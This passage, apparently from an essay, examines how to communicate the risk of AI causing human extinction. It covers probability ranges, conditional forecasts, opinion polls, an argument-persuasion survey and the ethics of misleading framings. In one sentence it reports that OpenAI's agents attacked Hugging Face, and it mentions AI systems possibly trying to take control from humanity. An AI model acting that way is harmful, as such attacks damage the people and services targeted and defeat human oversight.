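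A range conveys more uncertainty than a single figure and is harder to mistake for a measurement. But "between 0.4% and 3%" might describe how far two groups of forecasters disagree or how unsure one speaker is, so the speaker should say which. Listeners can also choose whichever end suits them. For a single decision, the range reduces to one number. Someone who thinks every figure from 1% to 20% is equally plausible should act as if the risk were about 10%. The range is still informative because it shows that new evidence could change the speaker's mind a great deal.

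*We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations, would keep the single figure as long as everyone understands it as a level of confidence and not as lottery odds. That rule is reasonable for a seminar, but the reaction to Hubinger suggests that few people understand the figure this way unless the speaker explains it, and the explanation is the first thing cut from a headline.

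Another option is a conditional statement, like the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports expert estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel made these estimates for two futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

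| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These median answers are still judgements, but they separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous fast improvement would be. A single p(doom) combines the two. A listener who expects slow progress can accept the whole table. The drawback is that these estimates take longer to state than a single number. A journalist who turned "within the next decade" into "by 2030" could just as easily drop the "if", which would make the panel appear to have predicted a 10% chance of catastrophe.

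Forecasters can also predict smaller disasters, and people will be able to check those predictions. The same panel gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the general public 35%. Harford describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems do the forecasting. It covers disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. By his account, the systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe that large from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

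Forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked, which answers the complaint that nobody can ever check a prediction of extinction. If AI causes many more billion-pound losses than the forecasters expected, they will have reason to raise their other estimates. Such forecasts are also easier to believe, since a 62% chance of a disaster that kills 50 people does not sound strange.

But small disasters may be weak evidence about extinction. Asteroid forecasts work because the same physics governs small and large impacts. The panel mostly expected AI to cause harm through errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. A power cut that kills 50 people doesn't show whether an AI system would try to take control from humanity. Even the largest disaster on the list would leave about 7 billion people alive. Citing these forecasts makes the claim that AI is dangerous more credible, but a speaker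 still has to argue separately that AI could kill everyone.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* proposes that speakers drop the probability and examine what an AI system would have to do to cause disaster, which assumptions that requires, and where people could intervene. Its writers have spent their careers disputing predictions of environmental collapse, and they expect the new risks to look much like the old ones. Someone worried about extinction could use the same method and reach the opposite conclusion. Going through the steps takes much longer than writing a post on X, and an official with a limited budget will still ask how likely the disaster is.

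## What the public already believes, and whether arguments change it

Nearly all the advice on framing assumes that listeners will find extinction from AI a strange idea. Nanda made this assumption in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, about people who might change careers. If the wider public already believes that AI could kill everyone, advocates have less need to make the claim sound ordinary, and some of their methods may do harm.

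When a pollster raises the subject, most Americans seem to believe that AI could threaten humanity. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

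Pollsters asked the question again after Coxon's and Hubinger's posts of September 2026. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico within a week, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the breakdown. Quinnipiac University Poll published its results on 30 September. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a similar question put to 3,008 registered voters shortly before the posts.

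| Poll | What people judged | Strong answers | Adding milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | – | 53% (somewhat or very likely) |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% (likely) | – |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37% (almost certain or significant) | 63% (adding moderate) |
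| Quinnipiac, 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% (very concerned) | 73% (adding somewhat concerned) |
| ABC News, October 2026 | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% (high risk) | – |

The polls' results are more alike than their headlines. In each poll, between 27% and 38% of people chose a strong answer, even though the questions differed. The polls show majorities only when people who answered "moderate" or "somewhat" are also counted.

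Someone who sees a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity presumably puts that risk at 1% or more. If so, most Americans already accept the figure that Nanda wanted speakers to argue for. But he meant extinction within his lifetime, and the Politico question, as SmarterArticles words it, asked about "someday". A person could expect AI to destroy humanity in five hundred years and not object to anything companies are doing now.

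People outside America share this opinion. Public First put the same question to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Britain, Germany and France. According to Irtafax's Ukrainian report on the results, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 55–65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk, while 22–33% thought it very low or saw none. On average, 12% thought humanity's destruction almost certain.

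### Plausible, but far down the list

But AI ranks below several other dangers when pollsters ask people to compare them. In August 2025, two months before the Yahoo poll, YouGov asked 1,128 American adult citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%. Only 16% chose robots or AI. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found similar results elsewhere, with 9–16% choosing AI in each country.

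In an earlier poll, from April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults for the single most likely cause of extinction. About 4% said AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. The rise from 4% to 16% is not evidence of growing worry about AI, because the later poll let people choose three causes. The share choosing a pandemic also more than tripled.

In August 2025, only 16% put AI among their top three likely causes of extinction, behind asteroids. Only one thing can finish humanity off, so two causes can't each be more likely than not to do it, and anyone who thought AI would probably cause extinction should have put it first. Some may have chosen nuclear war because they imagined an AI starting one, and "destroy humanity" can suggest ruin as well as extinction. Even so, most of the 53% in October probably meant that AI might well do something terrible, not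 that it would more likely than not kill everyone.

Naming AI in the question also seems to matter. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 45% were not. Since AI is a technology, this question ought to get at least as much agreement as one about AI alone, yet Quinnipiac's question about AI got 73%. The polls were taken at different times, and Quinnipiac's question was easier to agree with because it asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival. But some people clearly do not think of extinction by technology until someone mentions AI, a possibility Elsey and Moss also raised in Britain.

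These polls show little sign that educated people find the idea stranger than everyone else does, though none of them settles the question. In the YouGov survey about technology, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 41% of all respondents. Those who had worked in the industry were less often undecided, and 51% were unconcerned. In August 2025, 21% of Americans with family incomes above $100,000 chose AI as a cause of extinction, compared with 15% of those with incomes under $50,000, though the richer group included only 242 people. Clearer Thinking found that demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in people's overall concern about AI.

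Nanda's listeners may have been embarrassed by the request that came with the claim. Nanda wanted them to consider giving up their careers, which is far more than a pollster asks of anyone. A civil servant might tell YouGov that AI could destroy humanity and still not want to raise it at a meeting with the Treasury. Soares's dinner with the elected official is consistent with this, since the official held a more extreme view than any guest had dared to express.

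### Believing it and carrying on

SmarterArticles finds the gap between belief and behaviour hard to explain. It argues that if half of Americans really believed AI was likely to destroy humanity, we would expect enormous petitions, boycotts and a bloc of single-issue voters. But in February 2026, about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London in what PauseAI called the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

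The essay also points out that AI was not among the 16 national worries listed in a Gallup survey of March 2026. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can't choose a worry that isn't on the list. The Argument's poll is better evidence because it measured belief and priority in the same people. It found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

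Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction from AI likely and gave AI priority. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of other voters who gave AI priority. These shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but the belief seems to make hardly any difference to whether someone treats AI as an important political issue.

The simplest of several possible explanations is that the belief is shallow. Answering "somewhat likely" requires no commitment, and a respondent who has never considered the matter may choose it because the question makes the danger sound credible.

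Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, explains this differently. He says people can sincerely hold a worrying belief, but it remains theoretical until they see the effects in their own lives. He and his colleagues noticed that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. In ABC News' poll, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but they split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally. The same people were far more likely to see a high risk of hacking (73%) or of many lost jobs (65%), which they have already heard about in the news, than of extinction (33%).

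People may also see nothing useful to do. Nuclear war tops lists of likely causes of extinction, yet hardly anyone changes their daily life because of it or expects protests to prevent it. We don't usually conclude that they are lying about their fear of nuclear war. A voter who feels equally powerless about AI could honestly tell a pollster that it worries them and still use a chatbot.

When pollsters ask about specific ways to respond, many people support them. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Most people in CBS News' survey wanted to slow AI but not stop it. As with the questions about extinction, answering commits respondents to nothing, so these polls don't show what voters would give up for any of these policies.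 But they suggest that an advocate speaking to the public can spend less time establishing that the danger is conceivable and more time explaining why it should matter now and what would reduce it.

### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

Katja Grace and Nathan Young wondered whether the arguments for AI risk that they found weakest would also fail to convince the public. In 2024 they surveyed about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round, and Grace wrote up the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*. She called the survey a "small and scrappy poll", done to satisfy their curiosity without careful analysis or error checking.

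Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. One of the eleven was a control. It was introduced, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

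Overall, the average estimate was 24% and the median 11%. The average is more than twice the median because some people gave very high answers. The median is close to the 10% that AI researchers gave in Grace's latest survey, which also counted disempowerment. Readers of a question that doesn't define "substantially disempowered" may imagine anything from permanent slavery to being unable to overturn a decision made by a bank's software.

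The way people entered their answer made a big difference to their stated p(doom). Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read any argument. Young suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and Grace agreed.

People using sliders also changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit 37% a second time if you don't remember choosing it. Some of the apparent changes of mind were accidental. But people who chose a range with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number. Grace found this surprising, because moving from one wide range to another requires a bigger change.

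In the main round, 65% of people gave the same estimate before and after reading, 20% (about 100 people) raised it, and 15% (about 75) lowered it. On average, the real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect and each person who changed their estimate was equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

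In the first round, which showed counterarguments below each argument, more people lowered their estimates (21) than raised them (7), and 12 did not change them. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. The counterarguments are the most likely explanation for the difference, although they compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning people within one.

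This result makes it awkward to present both sides. One reader found it embarrassing for humanity and suggested following each counterargument with a reply. Soares did roughly that at Harvard, and the audience still became more worried on average. Leaving objections unanswered is fair if the speaker has no answer, but misleading if there is a good one.

The control argument, which was about music, raises doubts about what people meant when they rated an argument. Every argument had an average rating between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the music argument ranked third most compelling but third from the bottom at raising people's estimates. Perhaps participants were rating whether AI would affect music, which is easy to believe, rather than whether this threatened humanity. Other answers are harder to explain. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

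The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes going out of control: people whose own goals are bad for humanity, destructive tools, and change that comes too fast. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent came next. Arguments about systems whose workings nobody understands and about the size of AI's effects were among the weakest, and the appeal to expert opinion came last. This order agrees with the polls in which people worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting alone, but it is uncertain. About 45 people read each argument, and on average nine raised their estimate and seven lowered it. Chance could easily change the difference between those two groups by four people, enough to move an argument several places.

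### How a low figure could reassure people

One reader offered an explanation for why the appeal to expert opinion failed. According to the argument, experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but more than half of the participants already gave a higher figure. Someone whose estimate is 11% has good reason to lower it after learning that experts say about 5%.

Psychologists call a number that pulls people's estimates toward it an anchor. Suppose a listener ends up somewhere between their first estimate and the number they hear:

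new estimate = (1 − w) × first estimate + w × number heard

Here w is the weight that the listener gives to the number, from 0 for somebody who ignores it to 1 for somebody who adopts it. With a weight of one half, chosen only for illustration, the results are:

| First estimate | After hearing 1% | After hearing 5% | After hearing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.55% | 2.55% | 5.05% |
| 11% | 6% | 8% | 10.5% |
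| 50% | 25.5% | 27.5% | 30% |

A speaker who says 1% raises the sceptic's estimate in the first row and nearly halves the typical participant's in the second. Nanda's figure could therefore reassure the people he wanted to alarm, if they resemble Grace and Young's participants. It would work better on listeners like the forum reader who thought the risk might be one in a billion. Nanda was mostly worried about such people, who dismissed the danger altogether, and a lecture room of engineers may contain more of them than a national sample does.

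Someone who puts the risk at 11% may lower their estimate after hearing "at least 1%", even though that is consistent with what they already believe. People don't usually mention a minimum far below what they believe. If a builder says that your roof will cost at least $500, you will feel misled by a bill for $10,000.

The reader also doubted that the typical person truly expects an 11% chance of extinction, since the world would look quite different if so. People may pick a high number when a survey asks about doom, then drop it once they hear a more sober one. In that case the expert figure corrects an exaggerated answer and leaves the person about as worried as before. A 1% pitch could therefore do a lot of harm if listeners really believed the 11% figure, but very little if they made it up on the spot.

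A lower estimate also doesn't necessarily mean that an appeal to experts failed. Someone who moves from 11% toward 5% because experts say 5% has trusted them. Grace and Young's ranking measures only how much each argument raised people's estimates, so an argument that made everyone adopt the experts' figure would have ranked very low. Distrust could have played a part too. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, although they may trust academics more.

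If anchoring explains the result, the result should also be easy to reverse. The median AI researcher now says 10%, so the same argument with an updated figure should hardly move someone who starts at 11%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" should not lower that person's estimate at all. But someone who starts at 50% would still lower their estimate.

A researcher could test whether anchoring or distrust of experts is the better explanation by randomly assigning people to five groups. Four would read the same short case for AI risk, ending with no number, "at least 1%", "experts say 5%" or "experts say 10%". The fifth would read about something else. If anchoring is the explanation, "at least 1%" should raise the estimates of people who began below 1% and lower those of people who began above it. If people distrust experts, the two groups that read about experts should be less persuaded than the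 group that read the case without a number, whatever their starting point.

Half of each group should give an estimate only at the end, since people who gave one at the start may repeat it to seem consistent. Everyone should also say how worried they are and have the chance to act, for example by writing to a politician, in case their estimates fall but their worry doesn't.

Such a study would have to be much bigger than Grace and Young's. If people's changes in p(doom) have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (a guess), a researcher would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of two points. Five groups would require about 4,500 people, fewer than half the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments.

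### Changed answers and changed minds

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are the best controlled evidence that reading about extinction affects people at all, and the small pilot study with a three-minute article adds a little more. But the experiments and the Harvard study recorded only immediate answers.

An answer given a minute after an argument may reflect the argument, a wish to please whoever is asking, or the words still in the person's mind. If people's beliefs had really changed, they should still hold the new belief a month later, give a similar estimate whether they choose from buttons or type in a text box, and perhaps rank AI higher on a list of dangers that includes nuclear war. Nobody has shown that any wording of the extinction claim has all these effects.

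Opinion does change over longer periods, though not equally for everyone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Other recent polls also found more concern on the left. In ABC News' poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports little difference between the parties in the Politico poll, but adding up the answers reported in The Blaze gives 72% on the left and 61% on the right who saw at least a moderate risk.

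Clearer Thinking had found that political alignment made no significant difference to overall concern about AI, so the split may be peculiar to extinction or may have opened recently. Liberals and conservatives have presumably had access to much the same arguments since 2023, so the difference may come from who has been making and rejecting them. President Trump called the warnings a hoax, while Bernie Sanders proposed a law to ban superintelligence. YouGov's figures cannot show whether politicians caused the split or followed it. If they caused it, advocates may persuade more conservatives by finding a conservative to speak than by choosing between 1% and 10%.

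Jain expects events to change opinion faster than arguments do. He compares AI to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but how badly this would hurt Republicans in 2022 became clear only after the court did it. One of his colleagues worries that only a crisis will make voters care about AI.

So far, smaller shocks have not shifted every measure of public opinion. Quinnipiac asked Americans in March and again in September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and more than 100 million people saw Coxon's warning. In September, 53% expected more harm than good, hardly changed from March.

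## Whether a more acceptable framing is an honest one

Even if one framing persuaded far more people than the rest, advocates would still have to ask whether it gave those people a fair idea of what the advocates believe and want. One commenter on the EA Forum wanted to give the movement's popular work on global health more prominence "even if it means sacrificing pure epistemic integrity at times". But every speaker leaves things out, and most omissions are innocent.

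A speaker who reframes a risk might be simplifying, selecting, understating or misleading. Simplifying means leaving out details that would not change the listener's conclusion, such as how engineers train a neural network. Selecting means giving only some of one's true reasons. Understating means expressing a weaker belief than one holds. Misleading, which philosophers distinguish from lying, means creating a false belief using only true statements. Selecting and understating are often harmless, but either can mislead.

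### True statements that mislead

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is giving them as much relevant information as they need, so they draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. In his example, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy. If the student is actually brilliant at it, the teacher has misled the reader without writing anything false.

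Some philosophers think misleading is less bad than lying, because the listener draws the false conclusion herself and could have asked another question. Jennifer Saul challenged this view in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). She imagined a host who wants to kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy and cooks with peanut oil. When the guest asks about peanuts, he truthfully replies that he didn't put any in. He seems no better than a host who lies and says the meal is safe.

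The guest needed the missing fact to decide whether to eat. Advocates also ask people to make decisions, about their careers, votes or money, so leaving out a fact matters if knowing it would change their decision. Such an omission matters more on a poster or in a broadcast than in the ten-minute conversations Nanda had in mind, because the audience can't ask questions.

### Four cases

Suppose a speaker believes that AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and says "at least 1%". The statement is true, but it suggests an estimate far below 15%. Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, ran three experiments with climate forecasts that gave only a lower or an upper limit. Participants treated the limit as a clue to the forecaster's beliefs. When a forecast put an event's chance "over" some figure, they offered reasons why the event might happen. When it said "under",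 they more often offered reasons why the event might not happen.

Whether this is dishonest depends on how the speaker uses the number. "My argument works if you accept only 1%" describes the argument, whereas "I think the chance is at least 1%" sounds like the speaker's opinion. Nanda misled nobody, because he gave his best estimate alongside his threshold, but someone who repeats the 1% without his best estimate is understating the risk. The difference can affect policy. Someone who had heard only the 1% could not have guessed that Nanda's own estimates made him more favourable to measures like pausing than his published argument could justify, as he later told the critic who had calculated the cost of a pause.

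A speaker who says "pandemic preparedness" while aiming to prevent extinction is choosing which aim to mention. Better disease surveillance would also help against ordinary outbreaks, so an official who pays for it gets what she was promised. But the two aims can justify different spending. One commenter on Nanda's post argued that people who care mainly about the present should fund prevention and spend comparatively little on recovery from the most extreme disasters, while longtermists have reason to fund both. If the speaker uses a pandemic preparedness budget to build refuges where a few thousand people could survive the end of civilisation, the official has good reason to feel deceived.

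Vague framing may also work against the speaker's own goals. Nanda guessed that, by longtermist standards, work on milder disasters might be 3 to 30 times less efficient than work on the worst ones. If so, an official who takes "pandemic preparedness" in its usual sense may spend $30 million and do only as much to prevent extinction as $1–10 million spent on the speaker's real priority.

Opening with jobs while caring mainly about loss of control is also selection, and it is honest if the speaker believes what they say about jobs and doesn't let the audience decide whether to join while assuming that jobs are the main concern. Someone who warns of job losses because they have read that the message persuades people, but privately expects AI to create plenty of work, is insincere. A talk that gets to loss of control after ten minutes meets the second condition, but a campaign that leaves it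 for a later year probably doesn't.

Saying "extinction" to mean disempowerment makes the claim stronger. Suppose a speaker gives permanent loss of human control a 15% chance, and thinks everyone would die in a third of those cases. The chance of extinction is then 5%, and calling it 15% would be false. The difference matters because some listeners would think a world where AI governs well-fed people is much better than one where everybody is dead.

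A true statement about "existential risk" can cause the same confusion if listeners take the term to mean extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that the media repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction. A speaker who knows that listeners will misunderstand the term is partly responsible for the confusion.

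### What listeners infer about the speaker

The argument for selecting which reasons to present is that everyone has to do it. A doctor who recommends exercise to a patient worried about his heart doesn't also have to mention that it improves mood, even if that is why she exercises herself. If the reasons she gives are true and sufficient, the patient has lost nothing. Similarly, if a 1% chance of everyone dying is enough to justify a career in AI safety, the listener doesn't need to hear about 10¹⁶ future lives.

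This defence works better for Nanda than for many of the people he was advising. He is not really a longtermist, so he can leave out longtermism and still describe his motives accurately. But he thought most people who design introductory courses are longtermists. If they leave it out, listeners may assume that the organisers mainly want to save people alive today, and may be surprised later to learn that the organisers care far more about the last 1% of deaths than the other 99%.

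Listeners use a speaker's motives to predict what they will ask for next. If a parent signs a petition about chatbots for children, the organisers may later cite her as a supporter when they call for a halt to advanced AI. Her reasons for signing were true and were enough to support the petition, but not enough to support a halt.

No study seems to have tested how people react when an advocate for AI safety reveals a larger concern. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) provides the nearest evidence, from a study of vaccines. In November 2020, its 328 British participants imagined a government announcement about a new COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Everyone then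 learned that the best research put it nearer 40%.

The two groups trusted the government representative equally after the announcement. After the correction, trust fell in both, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further, by a similar amount. Batteux and colleagues had expected the uncertain message to do worse at first, but it did not. However, the messages differed in wording as well as numbers. The confident one said the vaccine "will significantly drive down the infection rate", while the other said it would "hopefully" do so, so people may have been reacting to the broken promise.

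Dries, McDowell and colleagues found something similar in *When evidence changes*, a study with 800 participants. A fictitious health authority announced that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, and participants later saw evidence that this was wrong. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start, and that explaining the uncertainty did not seem to do harm.

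Admitting uncertainty also appears to do little initial harm to trust. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust, with 23 of the 28 showing no effect individually. The effect may still differ between listeners. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries and colleagues predicted that people would trust a source less for expressing uncertainty about evidence that fits what they already believe. If so, someone already frightened of AI may trust a speaker less for saying "1 to 20%, and nobody really knows".

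Balanced messages may not reduce trust either. The Communication Initiative describes an April 2021 experiment that compared messages about COVID-19 vaccines. One was a persuasive message adapted from the National Health Service website. Others were written to inform people, and covered the risks, the benefits and the quality of the evidence. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion about this kind of openness in the title of their paper, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*.

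These findings support giving a full range, such as "I'd say 5 to 25%, but my argument needs only 1%". They are less useful for judging advocates who talk about jobs or pandemics while holding back their main concern. The health officials in the experiments were wrong about a fact, and may have been so in good faith. Those advocates would have known their main concern all along, which most people would probably find harder to forgive.

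### Values inside the definition

Cremer and Kemp, who both work on catastrophic risk, object to a different kind of concealment. They argue that the field's usual definition of existential risk contains moral views most people don't hold. They trace these views to total utilitarianism, longtermism, and transhumanism, the belief that there is value in humans becoming, or being replaced by, enhanced or digital beings.

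Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity." Many people would call a society a success if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, but Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition would put it in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that the underlying views are unusual. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey measured what ordinary people want from the future, and Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be correct. They object to a small, wealthy and well-connected group settling the matter for everyone else.

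Neutral wording can make an author's values harder to notice. Ord defines existential risk as a threat to "humanity's long-term potential" and leaves people to decide later what that potential is. But Cremer and Kemp say that he devotes much of his book's last chapter to expansion into space, and that he counts a permanent return to pre-agricultural life as a catastrophe but doesn't explain why. They prefer Bostrom's open commitment to transhumanism in one respect, because readers can see it and disagree.

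The same objection could apply to Nanda's advice. If an introductory course leaves out the moral philosophy but the organisation running it still uses longtermism to choose its projects, newcomers can't question that premise because they haven't heard it.

One reply is that extinction is bad on nearly every moral view, so utilitarians, parents, religious believers and people who just want to live can all oppose it for their own reasons. Cremer and Kemp largely agree. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. They recommend studying the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. Nanda's pitch comes close to this, as long as the speaker means extinction and does not start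 talking about humanity's potential.

"Nearly every" leaves out people who think the harm humanity does to animals outweighs the good in its survival. Nanda himself was surprised by how little effective altruists had discussed whether the future would be bad by that standard.

A larger difficulty is that people can agree extinction is bad and still disagree about what to give up to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's case for extreme surveillance and policing to stop anyone from using a dangerous technology. Some people would accept such measures, and others would find them appalling. Slowing AI is also contentious, since a transhumanist may see delay as a danger in itself while someone else sees it as ordinary caution. An advocate can leave these disagreements out of an introduction, but should bring them up before asking people to support a policy that depends on them.

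### Who joins, and how they reason

A framing also affects who joins. One of Nanda's commenters feared that people who accept only the risk might trade safety for power, and some arithmetic shows why. Adding 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction means 8 million expected lives lost if only people now alive count, or 10 trillion with Bostrom's low estimate of future lives. The head of an AI company who believed that getting ahead of rivals would save 20 million lives could accept the extra risk on the first calculation but not on the second.

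Teaching recruits longtermism would not reliably prevent this. Someone who thinks trillions of lives depend on the right people building AI first may feel entitled to take extraordinary measures to make sure they do. Cremer and Kemp share this worry and fear that the field could recommend responses that do more harm than good.

Other critics feared that a movement whose members are taught only a conclusion might not notice if it is wrong. A writer on the EA Forum gave the example of the early 2010s, when effective altruists mostly funded global health charities. The writer thought that if they had taught newcomers only that some charities are very effective, the movement would have taken much longer to identify existential risk as a priority. The writer, who gave the whole argument about a 50% chance of being right, also feared that people who joined because the risk was high would leave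 if it fell. But leaving would be a mistake only if longtermism is true. A recruit who never accepted longtermism and learns that the risk is tiny has good reason to work on something else.

Nanda had himself raised the danger of a closed-minded movement and thought the concern valid, but he was willing to accept that risk to get more people working on AI and biotechnology. His advice was about introductions, and he still wanted people to learn later how to compare causes and think for themselves. He also distinguished caring about evidence from being willing to switch to any cause that turns out to be better, and thought recruits needed only the first to notice if AI were much less dangerous than they had believed. A commenter who had worried that the pitch would weaken the movement's commitment to truth changed their mind after this reply.

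Nanda was not much troubled by the chance of missing a better cause. His own estimate of the risk was high, so he didn't expect to find a cause more than perhaps two to five times as important. Certain extinction is only about seven times as likely as a 15% chance of extinction, but a hundred times as likely as a 1% chance. A newcomer who has accepted only the 1% figure therefore has much more reason than Nanda to keep looking for bigger problems.

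Including the philosophy does not guarantee independent thought either. Nanda suspected that many people who call themselves longtermists have doubts but defer to what they take to be the movement's consensus. Someone replied that they had never met a professional who deferred on the philosophy, but had often heard people say they were unsure about the factual claims. Nanda also wrote that spending time with effective altruists makes his work feel more motivating and higher in status. Most people need such encouragement, but it gives them a reason to overlook evidence that the danger is small.

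### Tests a speaker could apply

A speaker can start by imagining that the listener learns the speaker's full view the next day, and then consider whether the listener would say, "I would have decided differently if you had told me." The listener may well think the view is silly, but that isn't a sign of dishonesty. A student who chose AI safety because of a 1% risk would probably not complain on learning that the speaker believed 15%, since the higher figure gives her more reason to do the work. A legislator who voted against a pause because an expert witness said "at least 1%" might be furious to learn that the witness believed 15%.

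Another test is whether the speaker could answer a direct question without taking anything back. If someone asks, "Is this really about jobs?", an honest answer might be, "I do worry about jobs, but I worry more about losing control of AI." If that answer would make the campaign fail, it relies on nobody asking. People can't question a poster, but the group behind it can state its main concern on the web page the poster advertises.

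Advocates can also ask whether they would be happy for their audience to read their strategy. Trippenbach and colleagues do well on this test because they published their reasons for starting with jobs and children. But few parents who sign a petition will read a strategy paper, so publishing those reasons does not replace telling parents directly.

An opponent could also use this tactic. Suppose the head of an AI company privately puts the risk at 15% but tells Parliament it is "less than 20%", letting his listeners assume he means 2%. His statement is true, but most safety campaigners would call it misleading. They should apply the same standard to a speaker who believes the risk is 15% but says only that it is "at least 1%".

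A speaker can usually pass these tests in a sentence or two. For example, they could say, "I work on this mainly because I think AI could kill everyone. You don't have to agree with me to want chatbots tested before children use them." Nobody has measured how many listeners such a statement would put off.
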